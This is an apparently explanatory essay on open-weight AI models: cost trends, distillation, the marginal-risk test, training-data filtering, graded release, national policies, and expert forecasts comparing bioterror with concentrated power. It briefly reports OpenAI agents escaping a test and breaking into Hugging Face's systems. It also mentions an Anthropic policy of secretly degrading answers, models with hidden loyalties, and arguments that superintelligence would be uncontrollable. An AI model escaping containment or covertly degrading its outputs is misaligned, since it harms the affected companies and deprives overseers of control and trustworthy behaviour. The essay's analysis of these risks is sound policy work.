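Even if nobody published any weights, each year more groups could build a model of a given strength. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed for the same result halves every 8.4 months, which would cut the requirement about 140-fold over five years. It also cites a projection that the total cost of training would fall 1,000-fold in five years, from $100 million to $100,000, for example. That would require computing itself to become about seven times cheaper.

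For example, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth as much computing to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

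A developer can also lose some control of a model without losing its weights, because other companies can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. They collect its answers and train a weaker model to imitate them, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

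Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, was the best open-weight model at writing attack code when the British and American governments tested it, but it was far behind the leading American models. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the gap. One possible reason is that closed models refuse many requests for attack code, so their outputs contain fewer examples to learn from.

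Companies that want to prevent distillation have to watch their customers. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski criticizes the company for assuming the decision was its to make.

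### How long a restriction can hold

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Its *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for early 2026. That lag is larger than it sounds, because the gap on Epoch's index was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models are further behind in hacking. AISI estimated in July 2026 that they trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Epoch put the lag at six to seven months. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their results don't show whether the gap is still closing.

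The practical gap may be wider than the gap in scores. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more reliable than open models with similar scores. The comparison also leaves out the leading laboratories' unreleased models. But AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

If the lag in hacking stays near six months, withholding a new model's weights will keep its abilities from most attackers for about that long. By that measure, open models would have matched Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, by about October. But AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability. The delay could also be shorter in practice if attackers need only an ability that open models already have.

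Running an open model can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. According to Epoch, models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip have matched the best performance of a year earlier. A government that monitored data centres would not detect people running these models at home.

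### The marginal-risk test

Releasing a model with a dangerous ability adds less risk if people can already get that ability elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed judging a release by its marginal risk. Marginal risk is how much the release increases the danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow.

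*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step test by Kapoor and colleagues. An assessor describes who might do what harm, then works out how likely that harm is without the open model and how well existing defences deal with it. The assessor next looks for evidence that release would add to the danger, asks how hard the extra danger would be to defend against, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to research on seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, cyber attacks and scams, and found that most of the studies had not clearly shown how much open models added to the danger.

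One possible worry about OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is that someone with little training will use it to make a known virus. That person already has the internet and other AI models, but still needs materials, laboratory skill and possibly a DNA order that passes screening. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical biology. That result is less alarming because DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, scored about as well as gpt-oss.

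OpenAI also trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. In the laboratory trial from that summer, novices with even stronger models did not clearly outperform those with only the internet. The release therefore probably added little risk. The main uncertainty is what a more skilled user could do in a laboratory, which good answers to written questions don't show.

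The same test might produce a different result for a model released now, because Anthropic judges that its strongest models have passed its first threshold for biological weapons. The first open model to reach that level would add something people could not already download, though nobody has measured how much.

Evidence from computer security is more direct. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An assessor would still have to compare this with what a skilled hacker or a closed model could do, but the extra danger is no longer hypothetical. Mozilla could reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

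The test also has a weakness, which is that small increases in risk can add up when developers apply it to one release after another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this problem. If each new model raised the risk by only 5 per cent over the last one, each might seem acceptable, but the risk would double after 15 releases. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2023.

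One developer's release also changes the comparison for everyone else, which makes open release a good example of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten companies have equally dangerous models and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its model closed. The chance that at least one will publish is still about 65 per cent, and once one does, the others can correctly say that their own releases would add little.

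### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer could try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material, so that a hostile user has less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents about biological threats from the training data, using a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and an AI classifier to check the flagged ones. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on the filtered data and some on the full set.

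The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats to try to restore the missing knowledge. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after ordinary training, which makes filtering much better protection than a refusal that a user can easily train away.

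But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so an attacker with the right documents would get some help. The models were also far smaller than today's best, which may be able to work out missing facts from ordinary biology. And the method seems less suited to preventing hacking, because attacking software takes mostly the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

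Anthropic got a weaker result in 2025 when it filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so the filter cut the model's margin over guessing by about a third. Scores on harmless subjects barely changed.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows how effective safeguards for open models will be. Filtering training data still looks worthwhile for biology, since it takes few resources and doesn't depend on the user's cooperation. But a developer has to do it before training, so it cannot help with models people have already downloaded.

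### Open weights as a check on power

The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may say and do. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to the power of social media companies, and think it matters more as people get more of their information through AI. Anyone can adapt an open model to follow different rules. Konwinski thinks many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but that good intentions don't amount to a system of governance.

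A government could also use closed models to control its citizens. It would only need to pressure a few companies to make every popular assistant avoid a subject or report on its users. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models can help prevent this kind of control. It helps here that release is permanent, because a new dictator could not withdraw copies that people already had. In the story of Apex AI, where every adviser that citizens consulted favoured the same company, citizens might have got a warning from an independent model.

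Outsiders can also inspect an open model for hidden loyalties, which auditors have failed to find when they could see only a model's answers. Outsiders may still miss some, especially since most open-weight developers keep their training data secret.

Open models can help people defend themselves when companies won't. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used open models in its defence because it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones, according to an executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

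The main reply is that weights are of limited use without computing power. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take a lot of computing and expertise to run and adapt, so they expect misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. The same requirements stop ordinary people from using these models to match a government. At AISI's estimate of $46 for a long run of GLM-5.2, a campaign group with $10,000 could pay for about 200 such runs, while a government with $1 billion could pay for more than 20 million.

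This makes open weights a poor defence against a drone army or a company that has automated its own research. A lone attacker may need only one successful plan, while people who want to restrain a government have to keep up with it for years. Zuckerberg's safety argument also depends on large institutions having far more computing than everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that open weights will spread power more evenly.

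People can check a powerful actor without being as powerful themselves. A journalist who wants to analyse leaked documents, or a citizen who wants an adviser that the government cannot read, may need only one modest computer to run an open model. Open release therefore helps people find out what the powerful are doing more than it helps them resist by force. Konwinski also wants to give independent researchers shared access to computing on the scale of the leading companies, though he accepts that the researchers' budgets would still be smaller.

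The public also depends on a few companies to keep releasing weights. Meta has shown how quickly a company can change its approach, and Interconnects expects some Chinese developers to run short of money. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that if Europeans adopt Chinese open models uncritically, they will only swap one dependency for another. If releases stopped, people could keep the old weights, but these would fall behind the models governments and companies used.

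### Between open and closed

Developers have options between publishing a model immediately and locking it away. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of access, based on a risk assessment and evidence of safety. A company might let approved researchers study a model's internal workings on its own servers, or lend the weights to a few secure institutions. Limited access supports safety research at much lower risk than full release, though LLaMA's leak shows how easily weights can get out when they are shared with a large group of approved users. It also does less to spread power, because the company still chooses who gets approval and can withdraw it later.

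Delayed release would give defenders time to prepare before everyone gets a model. If companies had to publish every model after a year, they could not keep any model to themselves permanently, but they would also have to publish the dangerous ones. A better rule would make release depend on whether particular defences, such as DNA screening, were working. Either way, the delay lasts only until another developer publishes an equally good model.

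Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek adopted a version of graded release on 3 December 2026. Before publishing a model, the company will test it without the safeguards of its hosted service. A model weaker than the strongest existing open model in the relevant area needs only to pass the usual safety tests. A stronger model also needs further analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee. For a model that matches the best closed models, DeepSeek must also show a sufficient margin of safety.

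The lowest level amounts to a marginal-risk test and has the same weakness, because DeepSeek can publish more without extra review whenever a rival publishes a stronger model. The committee's members come from the company's own teams, and outside experts join only when needed, so the committee may struggle to block a release the company badly wants. Still, DeepSeek is a major open-weight developer, and it has now said it might hold a model back.

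### American, Chinese and European policy

In 2024 the Biden administration decided against restricting open weights and recommended watching for evidence of danger. The Trump administration has so far reached a similar result. In August 2026 it told companies that its voluntary testing programme would cover only closed models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds that this applies "at least for now". The programme therefore leaves out the models that nobody can correct after release. Testing them would have warned defenders what to expect, even if the government could not stop a Chinese company from publishing them.

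The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a July New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them. A ban could keep a model out of American companies and government offices, but a criminal could ignore it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. The most obvious point is the supply of chips, before anyone has trained the model.

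Companies on both sides have money at stake. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights would increase competition and give Americans more control over the technology they use. Microsoft sells access to open models, and many other supporters of the letter would benefit from weaker competition from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also signed the letter, but the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, whose low prices threaten their business.

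Hedlin wants the United States to make its own safer open models so that China does not dominate the field. Amazon released its first open-weight model around the start of December, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). Safer American models could give honest users a better choice, but attackers could still pick whichever model suited them.

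China's government has begun to claim more control over what its companies publish. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export licences for the most advanced AI models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says the draft would cover any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best on one of several measures. No Chinese model released by then had reached the training threshold, but four exceeded the parameter threshold.

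The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, which would cover a model only if it was also trained on data important to national security or public safety. The commerce ministry said it wanted to stop non-state groups from using AI to attack essential services. But the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for open-source exports, so it might not stop many releases. The government could still use the rule to block releases later, and companies would have a reason to publish before it takes effect.

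The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. It has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations.

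Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10^24 floating-point operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-5 took, though the two perform about equally well. European officials can also classify a model below the compute limit as a systemic risk, but they have to notice it first. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below any fixed compute limit. A limit based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but officials could apply it only after someone had trained and tested the model, and for an open model they would have to do so before its release.

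## How researchers and forecasters rank the two dangers

AI has not yet helped a small group kill millions or a ruler take permanent control, so nobody can calculate the odds of either from past cases. Researchers have asked experts to estimate them instead.

### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

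The researchers found experts through direct invitations, recommendations from colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They chose the risks they knew about from a list of 24 and rated only those. Expertise in weapons and cyber attacks was claimed by 84 people, and expertise in the centralisation of power by 80.

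For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the study, told experts to go by the worst. They answered once on the assumption that governments and companies would do nothing new about AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. These are the average estimates for the four risks closest to the two dangers:

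| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The experts put weapons three percentage points above power centralisation, but the two intervals overlap from 15.1 to 24.8 per cent, and each contains the other's average. All four intervals overlap from 16.9 to 21.6 per cent, so the study gives no good reason to rank either danger first. When all the experts, whatever their field, picked the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyber attacks came first with 26.8 per cent and power centralisation second with 23.5 per cent.

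The experts expected pragmatic measures to help less against power centralisation than against the other three risks. One explained that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical fixes cannot easily change. The experts expected measures to more than halve the risk from "competitive dynamics", a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger risks have more room to fall, but this cannot explain why competitive dynamics was expected to fall further than power centralisation, since it started lower. The researchers did not say which measures they meant, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

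### What the experts were rating

The study's categories match the two dangers only loosely. It defines power centralisation as any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits. A coup would count, but so might a few companies becoming extremely rich. Two experts gave examples about corporate power rather than a ruler whom nobody can remove. One justified a high rating by pointing out that ten companies, most of them AI companies, make up 38 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 share index. The other was thinking of large companies squeezing out start-ups.

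The category "Weapons and cyber attacks" covers governments that build autonomous weapons as well as lone attackers who use a chatbot, so some of the 21 per cent reflects the danger from a few powerful actors. The category may also include a lot of ordinary crime. One expert argued that cyber attacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to more than $100 billion in five years even if nobody died.

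The "dangerous capabilities" category overlaps with the weapons category because it includes misuse as well as accidents and AI that pursues its own goals. Saeri and colleagues say an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong in both. Adding the two figures would therefore count some catastrophes twice.

The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with pragmatic measures. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures, since one event could involve several risks, but if the risks were independent, there would be at least a 71 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes in five years. The list includes offensive content, so a chance of at least 5 per cent for every item suggests either that the experts were unusually worried or that the threshold for a catastrophe is easy to reach.

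People who study AI risks and volunteer for a survey about them are likely to be more worried than other specialists. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 took part. The experts also rated only the subjects they chose, so the gap between the ratings for weapons and power centralisation may partly reflect who chose each subject. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths produced probability estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

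A lower threshold may exaggerate one danger more than the other. The researchers' scale puts authoritarian lock-in on the same level as a million deaths, but they accept that it might be closer to 100 million deaths in severity. If the scale had more levels at the top, power centralisation might have ranked as the more severe risk, even if it remained slightly less likely.

### Forecasts of a human-caused pandemic

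Other researchers have asked narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

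The median expert put this at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at laboratory troubleshooting. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median was 1.25 per cent. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if developers also had to keep the weights of frontier models closed and protect the models against users' attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if major economies made DNA companies check their customers and orders.

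If the experts are right, those safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, which is a strong argument for adopting them. But the experts estimated only the risk of an epidemic. Keeping model weights closed also concentrates power, so their forecast is not enough to determine whether doing so would make the world safer overall.

The forecasters badly underestimated how quickly AI would reach these abilities. Most expected it to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. They then overestimated how much AI would help in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial before they were known. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5 per cent did. Virologists expected 40 per cent, while superforecasters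 (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 16 per cent. Knowledge of laboratory work does not seem to have made the forecasts more accurate, though the groups were small.

In the same survey, the median estimate for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, although the definition now included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. This is odd, because AI had already passed the virology test that respondents to the earlier survey had said would raise the risk to 1.5 per cent. The two surveys had different respondents, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But people may overestimate how much a hypothetical event would change their minds, or they may have learned to take test scores less seriously. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

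The forecasts also varied widely around these medians. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. Learning the trial's results and each other's forecasts brought their estimates closer together, though people can converge on a wrong answer.

A yearly risk of less than one per cent can still imply many deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The report equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Experts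 and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median figures, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

Even 1.5 per cent a year adds up to about 7 per cent over five years, a third of the Delphi experts' figure for weapons and cyber attacks. The Delphi category covers much more than epidemics, so both figures could be right. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in an earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters and experts both thought biological risks were less likely to cause a catastrophe than either AI or nuclear weapons.

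Forecasters must decide what counts as a seizure of power before they can put a similar figure on it. Officials can count the deaths in an epidemic, but it may take years to tell whether a government has become impossible to remove, and people will disagree in the meantime. Forecasts are therefore likely to be more precise about attacks by small groups than about tyranny, whichever is the greater danger.

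### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

Estimates show that people disagree but often don't show why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. When they paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, the two conclusions were inconsistent in 82 per cent of pairs, compared with 37 per cent for arguments about jobs.

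The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. On existential risk, the two sides mostly disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it.

LeCun is optimistic about both dangers. He argues people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, and that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter does. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody can keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy thinks AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, that some of the people who interact with them will be malevolent, and that humanity may not get a second chance after a failure. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement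 to different views on how fast AI will advance and whether society could recover from its mistakes.

LeCun's two arguments depend on each other. If breakthroughs spread quickly, a monopoly is less likely, but attackers get the same abilities sooner. His optimism about small groups is therefore justified only if defences spread just as fast. Spam filters are also a poor model for defence against biological attacks, where one failure could start an epidemic.

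Concentration also came up in the arguments about jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people. Koçak and colleagues treat this as a question about cause and effect, which evidence could help settle. Evidence alone cannot settle whether the disruption would be worth it, because that is a question of values.

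Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts. The language models also had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76 per cent of the conclusions. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers, but the models may still have made some arguments look more orderly than they were.

### Individual rankings

Amodei worries "substantially more" about people using AI to seize power than about individuals or small groups using it for destruction. He thinks AI could remove a ruler's need for people who might refuse orders. He does not give probabilities, so it is unclear whether he thinks a seizure of power is more likely or only that it would be worse.

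80,000 Hours ranks AI systems that seek power for themselves first on its list of world problems, and also counts extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics among the most pressing. Because it advises people on careers, it considers how neglected and how solvable a problem is as well as how large. A problem that few people work on can therefore rank highly even if another is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

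In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from AI that does not share human values and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. He did not give a separate figure for permanent tyranny. The pandemic figure includes the risk from weapons made by governments, so it does not measure the danger from small groups alone.

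Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also put AI takeover first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like current methods. If so, the other two dangers would be almost irrelevant, and a dictator who built a superintelligence would die along with everyone else. This argument doesn't apply to weaker AI, which might be enough to help with a coup or a plague.

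In 2021, Sotos ranked biologists above hostile superintelligence, at least as the nearer danger. Bostrom does not say in general whether small groups or tyrants are more dangerous.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which about 100 experts contributed, does not rank the dangers. It has a separate section on biological and chemical risks, as *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) notes, and sections on cyber attacks and on humans losing control of AI, but none on coups or permanent tyranny. The 2025 edition covered more subjects, including market concentration, but that section was mainly about society's dependence on a few AI companies. The report summarises published research, and researchers can test whether a model helps with virology much more easily than whether it would help a president stay in office illegally, so the lack of a section on tyranny does not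 mean that the contributors thought it unlikely.

### Why the rankings differ

Some of the disagreement is about timing. Small groups could attempt an attack with today's AI, but a ruler who wanted to replace an army with AI would need much better systems. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.3 per cent every year, and the chance of a permanent tyranny is zero for five years and 0.5 per cent a year after that. Over five years, the attack is the only danger, at about 1.5 per cent. Over thirty years, tyranny is more likely, at about 12 per cent compared with 9 per cent for an attack. The Delphi experts looked five years ahead and Ord looked a hundred, so they could rank the dangers differently without disagreeing about any particular year.

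People also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. A survey that counts only deaths leaves out a tyranny that keeps its subjects alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term future, even if people remain prosperous. They also argue that evidence of severe disruption is not enough to show that humanity would fail to recover. An epidemic that killed 100 million people would be one of the worst events in history, but civilisation would probably recover from it, whereas recovery from a permanent tyranny is impossible by definition. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future could therefore rank tyranny first even if it were ten times less likely, though someone who cares mainly about people alive today might not.

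Faster progress generally makes concentration of power look worse, because the leading company could pull further ahead and courts and parliaments would have less time to react. If progress is slower, rivals are more likely to catch up and more people will be able to use dangerous models, though defenders will also have longer to prepare. Fast progress could also make attacks by small groups more likely, if models become dangerous before screening of DNA orders improves.

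How people rank the two dangers also depends on which institutions they trust. Someone who expects courts, elections and soldiers to stop a coup will see less danger in giving a government control over advanced AI, while someone who expects health agencies to contain an outbreak will see less danger in letting everybody use it. The Delphi experts thought that most of the responsibility for managing AI risks should fall to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI, which are also the institutions that people worried about concentrated power trust least.
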